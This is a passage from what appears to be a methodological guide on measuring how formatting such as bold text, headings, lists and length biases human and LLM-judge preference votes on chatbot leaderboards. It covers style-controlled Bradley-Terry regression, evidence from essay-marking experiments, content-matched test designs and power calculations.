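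Replications have not supported the related idea that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported that students solved more trick mathematics problems when the problems were in a faint, hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts and found that difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct solutions. A project should not expect hard-to-read answers to make raters check more carefully.

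### Two answers side by side

Suppose two answers give the same advice on getting red wine out of a wool rug. One has three headings, key phrases in bold and space between the steps, while the other is two dense paragraphs. A rater who spends ten seconds on the pair will probably read little besides the headings and bold phrases. That rater will know what the formatted answer recommends but have only a rough idea of the plain one, and so should be more likely to choose the formatted answer. A careful rater who reads both to the end should be swayed less. Any effect should appear mainly when the two answers seem about equally good.

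The amount of formatting should also matter. Milosavljevic and colleagues point out that an item stands out by contrast with its surroundings, so one bold phrase in a paragraph should draw the eye more than twenty would. White space also makes text stand out by isolating it, but it makes the answer taller, so a hurried rater who doesn't scroll may see less of it.

If headings make an answer quicker to read, the two mechanisms should have opposite effects. Raters would spend less time on the answer, which should make them slightly less likely to choose it, but they would also find it easier to read, which should make them more likely to choose it. Votes alone could not separate these effects, but a record of reading time might.

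Attention could also work against a formatted answer. If a rater finds both answers bad, the attentional model implies that the rater should be less likely to choose the more conspicuous one. Bold type on an error could also count against an answer if the rater knows the subject, because it makes the error easier to find.

Layouts that hide one answer while the rater reads the other may strengthen the bias toward whichever answer the rater looks at longer. Caltech's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* describes an experiment in which this kind of bias was twice as strong when people could see only one item at a time. Raters are in a similar position when they switch between tabs or scroll between long answers.

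### Evidence from AI answers

Research on AI answers has tested only parts of this account. *Judging the Judges* collected too few human verdicts to establish a preference for Markdown or its cause. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. Voters may rely less on appearance as they learn more, or people who continue after one question may differ in other ways from people who stop.

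In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people reading chatbot responses and found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred ones. They compared different responses rather than the same response with and without formatting, so the result could reflect readers' interest in better content or their tendency to look at what they have already chosen.

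None of these three studies tested whether bold text or headings hold a rater's gaze long enough to change the vote, or whether a time limit increases their influence. The evidence that legibility affects whether people judge a statement to be true comes from single sentences of trivia, and a rater reading several paragraphs has much more information to judge from.

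## Estimating format effects from existing votes

A project that already has thousands of preference labels can look for format effects in them before paying for a new experiment. Arena votes are useful for this because they are plentiful and come from people asking their own questions. *compar:IA* (2026), the French arena's description of its data, argues that many biases toward longer or more formatted answers reflect how people judge rather than labeling mistakes, so they are hard to remove while votes are being collected. The arena released its votes partly so that researchers could study these biases afterwards.

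The standard tool is style control. It accounts for which chatbots wrote the answers, but not for the possibility that a chatbot uses more bold text on the questions it answers well.

### Adding format to the Bradley-Terry model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the two chatbots' scores alone. Style control adds a term for the differences between their answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·Δf)

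Here Δf lists the differences between the two answers, such as how many more bold phrases and headings A's answer has than B's. γ contains one coefficient per feature, and γ·Δf is the sum of each difference multiplied by its coefficient. Each chatbot has its own β, but all chatbots share the same γ, and fitting the model to the votes estimates both at once. A chatbot's β then describes how it would do against a rival whose answers matched its own on every listed feature.

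A one-unit lead on a feature multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation ahead on bold had 19 percent higher odds of winning, after accounting for the chatbots and four other kinds of formatting. That corresponds to γ = ln 1.19, or about 0.174. If two chatbots are equally strong and their answers differ only in this amount of bold, βA − βB is zero, the odds are 1.19 to 1, and A wins 1.19 / 2.19 = 54.3 percent of the time. On a leaderboard where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the advantage is 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points.

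### From stored votes to coefficients

The counts have to come from the text raters could see when they voted, and they depend on what the script searches for. The script for the Compar:IA study counts both numbered and bulleted list items, so it would find three in an answer with three numbered steps. *MedArena* (2026), which analyzed clinicians' votes on medical answers, counted hyphens and asterisks followed by a space, so it would find none in the same answer. A script that treats every line beginning with a hash mark and a space as a heading will also count Python comments unless it removes code first. Reading a few dozen answers next to their counts is an easy way to catch such errors.

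The next step is to take the difference between the two answers. Zilinskas and colleagues simply subtracted one count from the other. Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, divides the difference by the total:

(fA − fB) / (fA + fB)

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post in which the group then running Chatbot Arena introduced style control, uses answer length to explain the reason. Length is measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, but a 40-token answer is twice as long as a 20-token one, even though the difference is 20 tokens in both pairs. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

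The analyst then standardizes each difference by dividing it by its standard deviation across all battles (the arenas' term for comparisons). Otherwise, the coefficients for length and bold would be on different scales, since an answer may have hundreds of tokens but only a few bold phrases.

The fit is a logistic regression with one row per battle. Each row has +1 in the left chatbot's column, −1 in the right chatbot's column and 0 in every other chatbot's column, followed by the standardized differences. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost.

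Any analysis of votes needs a rule for counting ties. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena counted a tie as both a win and a loss and gave decisive votes double weight. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, does the equivalent by duplicating every vote and splitting the ties evenly. Dropping ties makes the gaps between models look slightly larger. If A wins 60 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 10, its win rate is 66.7 percent if ties are dropped and 65 percent if each tie counts as half a win.

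The bootstrap shows how much the coefficients could vary by chance. It draws battles at random from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then refits the model. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. For bold in the Compar:IA votes, the interval ran from 16.0 to 22.4 percent.

This procedure treats every battle as independent, although one user may have cast hundreds of votes. The public Compar:IA data does not identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not correct for this. A project that can link votes to raters should resample raters, each with all their votes, instead of single votes.

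Ready-made tools exist for most of these steps. Chatbot Arena's operator, later known as LMArena, published the code behind its leaderboards, with an example of style control. A dataset of 140,000 conversations from LMArena (2025) includes the token and Markdown counts for each vote.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS controlled for four features in 2024 and fitted the model three ways. The table gives the coefficients for a one-standard-deviation increase in the relative difference in each feature.

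| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length mattered far more than the other three features. With all four in the model, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length had about 28 percent higher odds of winning, compared with only 2 percent for an answer equally far ahead on bold text.

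Some models' ranks changed substantially. xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The direction of a change could depend on which features LMSYS controlled for. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length, fell to 13th when it controlled only for formatting, and stayed 10th when it controlled for both.

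*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues (April 2025), added emoji and tone to the model. They had a language model sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one, −0.043 for a negative one and −0.004 for emoji. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

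Chen and colleagues also reported simple win rates, which don't account for which chatbot wrote each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65 percent of the time. They suggest this is likely because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer the one that does it properly. In those conversations, the user asked for a harsh tone, but a control for tone still treats it as style.

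Style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The company, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two later adjustments. In August 2025, Arena returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began including votes from conversations that had started with a single chatbot. Those votes favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a feature for each bias. Other arenas have also adopted style control, including Scale AI's (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

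### The Compar:IA votes

The most detailed of these analyses, by Zilinskas and colleagues, began with 137,293 decisive votes in French. Its analysis of formatting excluded three chatbots with too few votes, which left 137,113 battles among 116 chatbots. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it was one standard deviation ahead of its opponent on a feature. All three columns adjust for which chatbots wrote the answers.

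| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Bold had the strongest association of any formatting feature in every column. The figure for bold fell in the last column, which covers only the 127,092 battles with complete language measurements. The change of sample does not explain the drop, because the figure was 20.4 percent in those same battles before the researchers added length and language.

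Length itself was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds, and vocabulary variety with 16.8 percent higher odds. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which makes it nearly unrelated to an answer's total length. Readability formulas added little. No pair of formatting features clearly had more influence together than the sum of their separate coefficients would predict.

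Individual votes are still hard to predict. Using the chatbots' identities and the formatting features, the model predicted the winner in 63.5 percent of the battles used to fit it. Adding length and all the language measures raised this to 64.2 percent.

The association with bold was much weaker in longer conversations. An answer one standard deviation ahead on bold had 30.1 percent higher odds of winning when the vote came after a single question, and 7.4 percent higher odds when it came after two or more. Both figures come from one fit that let each coefficient differ between the two groups. When the fit also included length and language, they were 15.8 and 3.1 percent. The figure for vocabulary variety changed much less, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent.

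The way the study counted bold may explain part of the drop. It counted bold phrases across all of a chatbot's replies in a conversation, and ten extra phrases might stand out in one reply but be barely noticeable spread over five. But list items and tokens were also totaled this way, and their coefficients fell far less.

The associations also varied by subject and task. The increase in odds associated with bold ranged from 15.0 percent in education to 63.7 percent in politics and government, although the smaller subjects had wide intervals. Code blocks seemed not to matter overall, but they were associated with 13.1 percent higher odds on coding requests and 6.1 percent lower odds on writing requests. The task figures are rough because the prompts were sorted with simple keyword rules. Still, a project that finds a coefficient near zero should check whether opposite effects have canceled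 out.

Adjusting for formatting left the overall pattern of scores almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.985 between the raw and adjusted ratings. Individual ranks still moved a long way. These were some of the largest changes:

| Chatbot | Raw rank | Rank after formatting control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
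| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

With length and language also controlled for, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live Compar:IA site applies style control by default. On July 27, 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The site uses a different set of votes, so its ranks do not match those in the study.

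### Correlated features share credit

Answers with more headings also tend to have more bold text and to be longer, so it is hard to separate the effects of these features on votes with a regression.

Suppose voters respond to bold, with a true coefficient of 0.2, and ignore headings. If the differences in bold and headings have a correlation of 0.7, a fit that includes only headings will give headings a coefficient of about 0.14, or 15 percent higher odds. Including both features corrects this on average, but makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they would be for uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 0.9, they would be 2.3 times as wide.

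The clearest sign of shared credit is that a feature's coefficient shrinks when other features are added to the model. In the Compar:IA results, the figures for headings and lists each fell by about 60 percent once the model included the other formatting. Treating the "alone" figures as separate effects would count the shared part several times. Multiplied together, they imply that an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features has 107 percent higher odds of winning, compared with 44 percent in the joint fit.

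In LMSYS's votes, length accounted for most of the effect it shared with formatting. Controlling for length cut the coefficient for bold by two thirds, from 0.056 to 0.019, while controlling for formatting barely reduced the coefficient for length.

Credit can also move between features from one batch of votes to the next. For *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people to compare the results. The agents received the votes, trained their chatbots further, and people voted again. Huang and colleagues applied Arena's style control to each round, with these coefficients and 95 percent intervals:

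| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) | Interval, first round | Interval, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 0.242 to 0.559 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.118 to 0.485 | 0.065 to 0.366 |
| Headings | −0.007 | 0.117 | −0.190 to 0.174 | −0.016 to 0.252 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.030 to 0.445 | −0.162 to 0.164 |

Taken alone, the first round suggests that bold affected votes and length perhaps did not, while the second suggests the reverse. The chatbots had changed between the rounds, and one chatbot's median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508, so voters were judging a different mix of answers. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the two intervals for bold overlap. The four coefficients add up to 0.68 in one round and 0.73 in the other, so in both rounds an answer one standard deviation ahead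 on all four features had about twice the odds of winning. This total is safer to report than any single coefficient.

### Coefficients on different scales

Bold was the strongest formatting feature in the Compar:IA study and the weakest of the four features in LMSYS's. The two studies measured differences in bold in different ways, so this contrast doesn't show that French voters care far more about bold.

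| Bold phrases in A and B | Simple difference | Difference divided by total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 40 and 0 | 40 | 1 |

If the difference in bold phrases is divided by their total, 1 against 0 counts as much as 40 against 0. With simple subtraction, 40 against 30 counts as much as 10 against 0. Each formula is a guess about what voters notice, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with LMSYS's because the formulas differ. The treatment of extreme cases also affects the estimates. When they capped the largest 1 percent of differences in each direction, as they did for some analyses, the figure for bold with the other formatting was 22.3 percent instead of 19.0.

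Studies that use the same formula can still get different estimates. Huang and colleagues followed Arena's method and got coefficients of 0.294 and 0.222 for list items, compared with LMSYS's 0.031. Both of their intervals lie well above the older value, so something other than the formula must have changed. The voters may have differed. One standard deviation may also represent a different amount of list use among ten chatbots trained from the same base than in a large public arena.

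Results are easier to compare when a study reports the standard deviation in ordinary units. For example, 19 percent higher odds per standard deviation of bold is about 1.8 percent per bold phrase if one standard deviation is 10 phrases, but 4.4 percent if it is 4.

### Adjusting away real quality

The most serious problem can't be detected from the regression output. In a hypothetical example, two chatbots answer factual questions. A is right 80 percent of the time and B 50 percent, independently of each other. Both write a list when their answer is right and a vague paragraph when it is wrong. The format doesn't influence voters. If only one answer is right, they choose it 90 percent of the time. If both are right or both are wrong, they choose either with equal probability.

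| Who wrote a list | Share of battles | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 40% | 90% |
| Only B | 10% | 10% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 50% |

A wins 62 percent of these votes overall, which puts it 85 points ahead in the raw ranking. When the two answers have the same format, A wins exactly half of the battles, so style control sets βA − βB to zero. It attributes A's entire lead to lists, with a coefficient of ln 9, or about 2.2. The adjusted ranking therefore rates the two chatbots as equally good, although one of them is right far more often.

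The same table would arise if voters chose answers because of their lists and ignored accuracy. In that case, removing the 85 points would be correct. More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Marking which answers were right would help only if some right answers had no list and some wrong answers had one.

LMSYS acknowledged that controlling for length can penalize a model for writing out its reasoning, which makes the answer longer but may also make it better. Length-controlled win rates, an earlier adjustment that style control builds on, carry the same risk.

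Some results that look like evidence of bias are consequences of the method. In the Compar:IA study, the more formatting a chatbot used, the more its rating fell after adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98. But the adjustment subtracts roughly γ times a chatbot's average lead in formatting, so it lowers the ratings of heavy formatters whether or not their formatting helped readers. Chatbots that formatted more also had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. That could mean that formatting wins undeserved votes or that better chatbots format more.

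Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting had merely misled voters. If it had, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to benchmarks that do not depend on preferences. They compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks, each time using only the chatbots that appeared in both. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, covered 38 of them. Its correlation with the ranking was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after formatting control, and 0.635 after the full adjustment for length and language. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664.

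Formatting control lowered agreement with all seven benchmarks and slightly raised agreement with four versions of LMArena's ranking, but chance could explain each of these changes. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two chatbots whose live ranks had moved so much. The test therefore does not support the idea that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. It does not show that the raw ranking is better either, partly because a benchmark that checks final answers gives no credit for a clear explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

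In one case from Huang and colleagues' votes, style control nearly erased the leader's advantage. They included NVIDIA's own chatbot as a reference, built from the same base model as the chatbots trained by agents. In the first round, it scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained chatbot scored 1,161, but with style control the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. After the second round, they collected extra votes comparing NVIDIA's chatbot directly with the next version of the agent-trained one. NVIDIA's won 39 of the 65 battles and lost 18, but style control again put the two almost level, at 1,061 and 1,054. We cannot tell from these votes whether the length and formatting of NVIDIA's answers misled raters or made the answers more useful.

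## Testing format effects with the content held fixed

To test whether formatting changes the labels raters give, a project can reformat an answer without changing what it says, then randomly assign each rater one of the two versions. If the content really is the same, any systematic difference in the labels must come from the format. This content-fixed comparison can show whether formatting causes labels to change, a question that style control leaves open. Education researchers have run such tests on student essays since the 1920s and encountered most of the problems that a test on AI answers has to solve.

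### The same essays in handwriting and in type

In 1927 a researcher named James asked teachers to mark four school compositions of average quality, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked them again with the handwriting swapped. Legibility made a difference of 9 points, according to *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011), a meta-analysis of experiments on how an essay's appearance affects its mark.

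Typing lowered essay scores in a study by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, whose researchers had expected it to raise them because neat handwriting did. The study, *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992), is better known from its 1994 journal version by Powers and colleagues. Education Week (1994) reported that 32 people taking a pilot test for teachers each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Typists then typed the handwritten essays and copyists wrote out the typed ones, keeping every error. Trained readers who did not know the purpose of the study scored all the versions. The essays first written by hand scored significantly lower when typed, and those first written on a computer scored slightly higher when handwritten.

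Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, found the same pattern in essays by children in grades four, eight and ten. On a scale from 4 to 20, the eighth graders' essays averaged 16.1 in handwriting and 13.9 in type. This seems to be partly because type makes mistakes easier to see. Two readers who marked every error they noticed found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in type and 4.7 in handwriting. Markers also expected typed work to be a finished version, and some felt closer to a child whose handwriting they could see.

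Graham and colleagues combined seven comparisons of this kind. The handwritten version scored higher in all seven, by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.32 to 0.64. An effect of that size would move a typical essay from the 50th percentile to about the 32nd if it were typed. Poor handwriting lowered scores even more, by 0.76 standard deviations on average. Markers penalized both messy handwriting and typed text, the neatest format, so a project can't safely guess the direction of a presentation effect from which version looks tidier.

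Ordinary training in how to score essays did not remove the effect in any of these experiments. Training about the effect itself worked better, though nobody knows how much better. ETS trained a new set of readers this way and reduced the gap by about 25 percent, but it also double-spaced the typed essays, so the training may not account for the whole reduction. In *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (2004), Russell and Tao showed four markers the earlier research, had them score the same essays in both forms and discuss the differences, and suggested that they keep a mental count of errors. These four gave handwritten essays an average of 15.1 and typed ones 15.2, while eight markers with only the usual training gave the same essays averages of 15.3 and 14.0. However, the specially trained group was very small, and its members knew which difference the researchers hoped to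 remove.

In the same experiment, when Russell and Tao printed the typed essays in a font that resembles handwriting, the average score rose to 15.8 and the gap disappeared. But four of the eight markers complained that the font was very hard to read or tired their eyes, and some said they had scored on a general impression. The font may have removed the bias partly by stopping markers from reading closely, which the averages alone would not show.

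### Why separately generated answers do not isolate format

The largest reported preference for formatted AI answers comes from *Generative UI*, a Google paper by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026). The researchers built a system that answers a prompt with a custom web page, and compared it with several simpler kinds of answer, including Markdown and plain text. Two raters judged each comparison and could choose "neutral". On 92 prompts from LMArena, raters preferred Markdown to plain text in 81.1 percent of judgments and plain text in 1.1 percent. On 100 information-seeking prompts, the figures were 84.0 and 13.5 percent.

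These numbers do not measure the effect of format, because Leviathan and colleagues do not report that the two answers had the same content. They describe the plain text only as model output "without markdown". If the model wrote each answer separately, the answers probably differed in substance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can produce different examples and facts from the same instruction. An instruction to avoid Markdown may also lead it to write less, or to leave out a comparison it would have put in a table. If the researchers instead deleted the Markdown from a finished answer, the words would match, but any tables might have become unreadable. Raters would then have compared good formatting with broken formatting rather than with good prose.

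A related experiment shows how much the content of the competing answer matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, compared interactive pages written by Claude 3.7 with ordinary chat answers. The pages won 84 percent of comparisons and lost 12 percent when Claude 3.7 had also written the chat answers. Against chat answers from GPT-4o, they won 69 percent and lost 30 percent. The margin fell from 72 points to 39 even though the formats being compared were the same. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers deleted the separate documents that Claude had attached to 26 percent of its chat answers, which may have removed some of those answers' content.

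Such experiments help a company decide which whole product to build, but they cannot measure how much bold type raises raters' scores in a labeling project.

### Tests of AI answers with matched content

The small annotation study in *Judging the Judges* was meant to hold content fixed. A language model wrote the same content in Markdown and in prose for 50 questions, and two annotators, the paper's author and a volunteer, saw 30 of these pairs with the Markdown rendered. One chose Markdown 63 percent of the time, and the other chose it half the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Together they chose Markdown in 34 of 60 verdicts (57 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 44 to 70). The paper describes no check that the content of each pair matched.

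The table gives the LLM judges' choices on the same 30 pairs.

| Judge | Chose Markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Llama and GPT-4o declared some ties, while the annotators declared none. With ties excluded, Llama chose Markdown in 22 of 23 cases (about 96 percent), a preference nearly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o chose it in 57 percent of cases, the same share as the annotators.

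A larger study suggests that people like lists much more than this. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and made two versions of an answer to each, one with more list formatting. Three online participants judged each pair, with the option to declare a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing. The models in the study chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs. If both figures describe the same models, the human majority must have favored the list in at least 74 percent of pairs, because a lower share would mean more disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also say the reward models preferred lists as much as people did, which would put the human figure near 90 percent.

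Majority voting accounts for some of the distance between these figures and 57 percent. If each person independently chooses the list with probability p, and nobody declares a tie, the chance that at least two of three people choose it is

3p² − 2p³.

When p is 0.67, the majority favors the list 75 percent of the time, and when p is 0.80, about 90 percent. The individual preference was therefore probably between 67 and 80 percent, and the lower end of that range is still compatible with the small study's interval. The instructions may also have contributed, since they asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which likely made them notice the formatting.

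Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker preference for lists in ordinary labels. In 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models, people chose the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was structured. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. Tests that hold content fixed may therefore exaggerate how much format matters in everyday labeling, where answers also differ in content.

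### Making two versions of an answer

A test should use answers from the prompts and chatbots that the project labels, because the effect of a format can depend on the topic. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in every comparison on mathematics but had no overall preference on creative writing. The test should also include some poor answers, since formatting may make their faults easier to see.

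The safest way to test format effects is to change the presentation and keep the words the same. For example, a script can delete the asterisks around bold phrases. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) changed only how stored text was delivered. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once, a difference that better content can't explain.

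Lists are harder to test because rewriting a sentence as a bullet can change its content. "Water the fern twice a week, unless the soil is still damp" can easily become "Water twice a week", which is worse advice. Whoever makes the list has to keep the exception, even if the bullet looks less tidy. A project should also decide which formats to change together. If one version has headings, bold and lists and the other has none, the test shows their combined effect but not which of them produced it.

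Rewriting can affect an answer even when the rewriter tries to change only the format. Wolfe, Bolton and Feltovich found in *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays from a Standardized Writing Assessment* that transcribed essays received lower scores than the originals, whether the student had first written by hand or on a computer. Researchers who compare original Markdown answers with prose rewrites could mistake this kind of damage for a preference for Markdown. To avoid this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used Reber and colleagues' method. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. ETS achieved a similar balance by converting its essays in both directions.

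Someone still has to check that the versions match. Russell and Tao's typists compared each typed essay with the original word by word, and a second person repeated the comparison. A further check of ten essays found three errors in 3,524 words. In two of them, the typist had corrected a child's spelling. Unnoticed corrections like these would spoil the test by changing the content as well as the format.

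With rewritten answers, checkers can list the claims in each version and look for them in the other. Both versions need the same numbers, exceptions, warnings and words such as "probably". In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer explains that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version was meant to differ mainly in wordiness, but it adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. A rater who chose the long answer might have wanted those facts. Checkers should reject such pairs before voting begins, so that nobody can drop a pair because its result is inconvenient.

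### Assigning the versions to raters

The simplest test is to show raters the two versions side by side and ask which is better. It needs relatively few votes, but raters can see that the words match. Some will guess the purpose of the test, and others will choose based on format because nothing else differs.

A test is more like ordinary labeling if each answer is compared with a rival answer to the same prompt. Half the raters see the answer in Markdown and half see it in prose, while the rival answer is the same for both groups. The format effect is the difference between the answer's win rates in the two groups. No rater sees both versions, so the test's purpose is much less obvious.

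Russell and Tao rotated the formats so that each marker scored every essay only once but worked with all the formats. The same method works for 200 test answers, each paired with a competing answer, with raters randomly assigned to four groups. The table shows the test answer's format and its side of the screen.

| Rater group | Answers 1–50 | Answers 51–100 | Answers 101–150 | Answers 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
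| 1 | Markdown, left | Markdown, right | Prose, left | Prose, right |
| 2 | Markdown, right | Prose, left | Prose, right | Markdown, left |
| 3 | Prose, left | Prose, right | Markdown, left | Markdown, right |
| 4 | Prose, right | Markdown, left | Markdown, right | Prose, left |

Every answer appears in all four arrangements, and every rater sees each arrangement equally often. The software should also shuffle the order of the answers for each rater, so that fatigue does not affect ratings of one arrangement more than the others.

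Randomizing which side each version appears on protects against careless raters as well as against a general preference for the left. In *Judging the Judges*, a third annotator chose the response labeled 1 in all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, this gave 14 votes to Markdown and 16 to prose. The author excluded the annotator, but including those votes would only have lowered Markdown's share from 57 percent to 53. If the Markdown version had always come first, including them would have raised its share to 71 percent.

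Raters should be able to declare a tie, especially in a side-by-side test, where a tie may be the most accurate answer. A forced choice turns a slight or nonexistent preference into a full vote. The results should report ties as well as wins. Suppose that in 100 verdicts Markdown wins 12, prose wins 8 and 80 are ties. Markdown has won 60 percent of the decisive votes, the same share as if it had won 60 of 100 with no ties, but in the first case format made little difference. Markdown's lead as a share of all verdicts shows this, since it is 4 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

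### Analyzing the votes by rater and by answer

Twenty votes from one person are less informative than one vote from each of twenty people. If that person prefers lists, all twenty votes will tend to favor them. Votes on the same answer are also correlated, because some answers suit a list better than others. Ignoring these correlations makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate both kinds of variation. For rater i and answer j in the test against rivals, with ties left out, one version is

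log-odds that the test answer wins = aj + (b + ui + vj)·F + c·L.

F is 1 if the answer is in Markdown and 0 if it is in prose, and L is 1 if it is on the left. The term aj is the strength of the prose version of answer j compared with its rival, and c is the advantage of the left side. The average format effect is b, and ui and vj are how far the effect for rater i and answer j departs from b. If b is 0.28, Markdown raises the chance of winning an even match from 50 to 57 percent.

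The spread of ui can matter as much as b. If half the raters strongly favor Markdown and the other half dislike it just as much, b will be near zero, but the labels will still depend on who rates the answers. Similarly, a wide spread in vj is a reason to look for the types of question on which format matters.

A study with two annotators can estimate what those two prefer, but it has almost no information about how much other raters would differ, and no statistical model can make up for that. The essay research has the same weakness. Graham and colleagues weighted the studies of typed essays by the number of essays, which ranged from 32 to 80, but one of those studies had only four markers. Their interval therefore probably understates how much the result could change with different markers.

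### How many verdicts a test needs

The interval of 44 to 70 percent around the annotators' 57 percent comes from the usual formula for a proportion p and n independent verdicts:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.57 ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/60) = 0.57 ± 0.125.

This result is compatible with a modest preference for prose, no preference, or a strong preference for Markdown. The uncertainty could be even greater, because the 60 verdicts came from only two people judging the same pairs.

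To plan a new test, a project first chooses the smallest effect it wants to be able to find. Power is the probability that the test will detect an effect of that size if it exists. For a side-by-side test of a true share p against 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with 80 percent power, the number of independent verdicts is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

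If raters truly prefer one format 57 percent of the time, the test needs about 400 verdicts to detect that preference reliably. With 60 verdicts, it would detect the preference less than one time in five.

| True share choosing Markdown | Independent verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 57% | about 400 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |

Detecting a preference rate half as far from 50 percent requires roughly four times as many verdicts. These figures count only decisive verdicts, so a project that expects a fifth of its comparisons to be ties needs about 500 comparisons to get 400 decisive verdicts.

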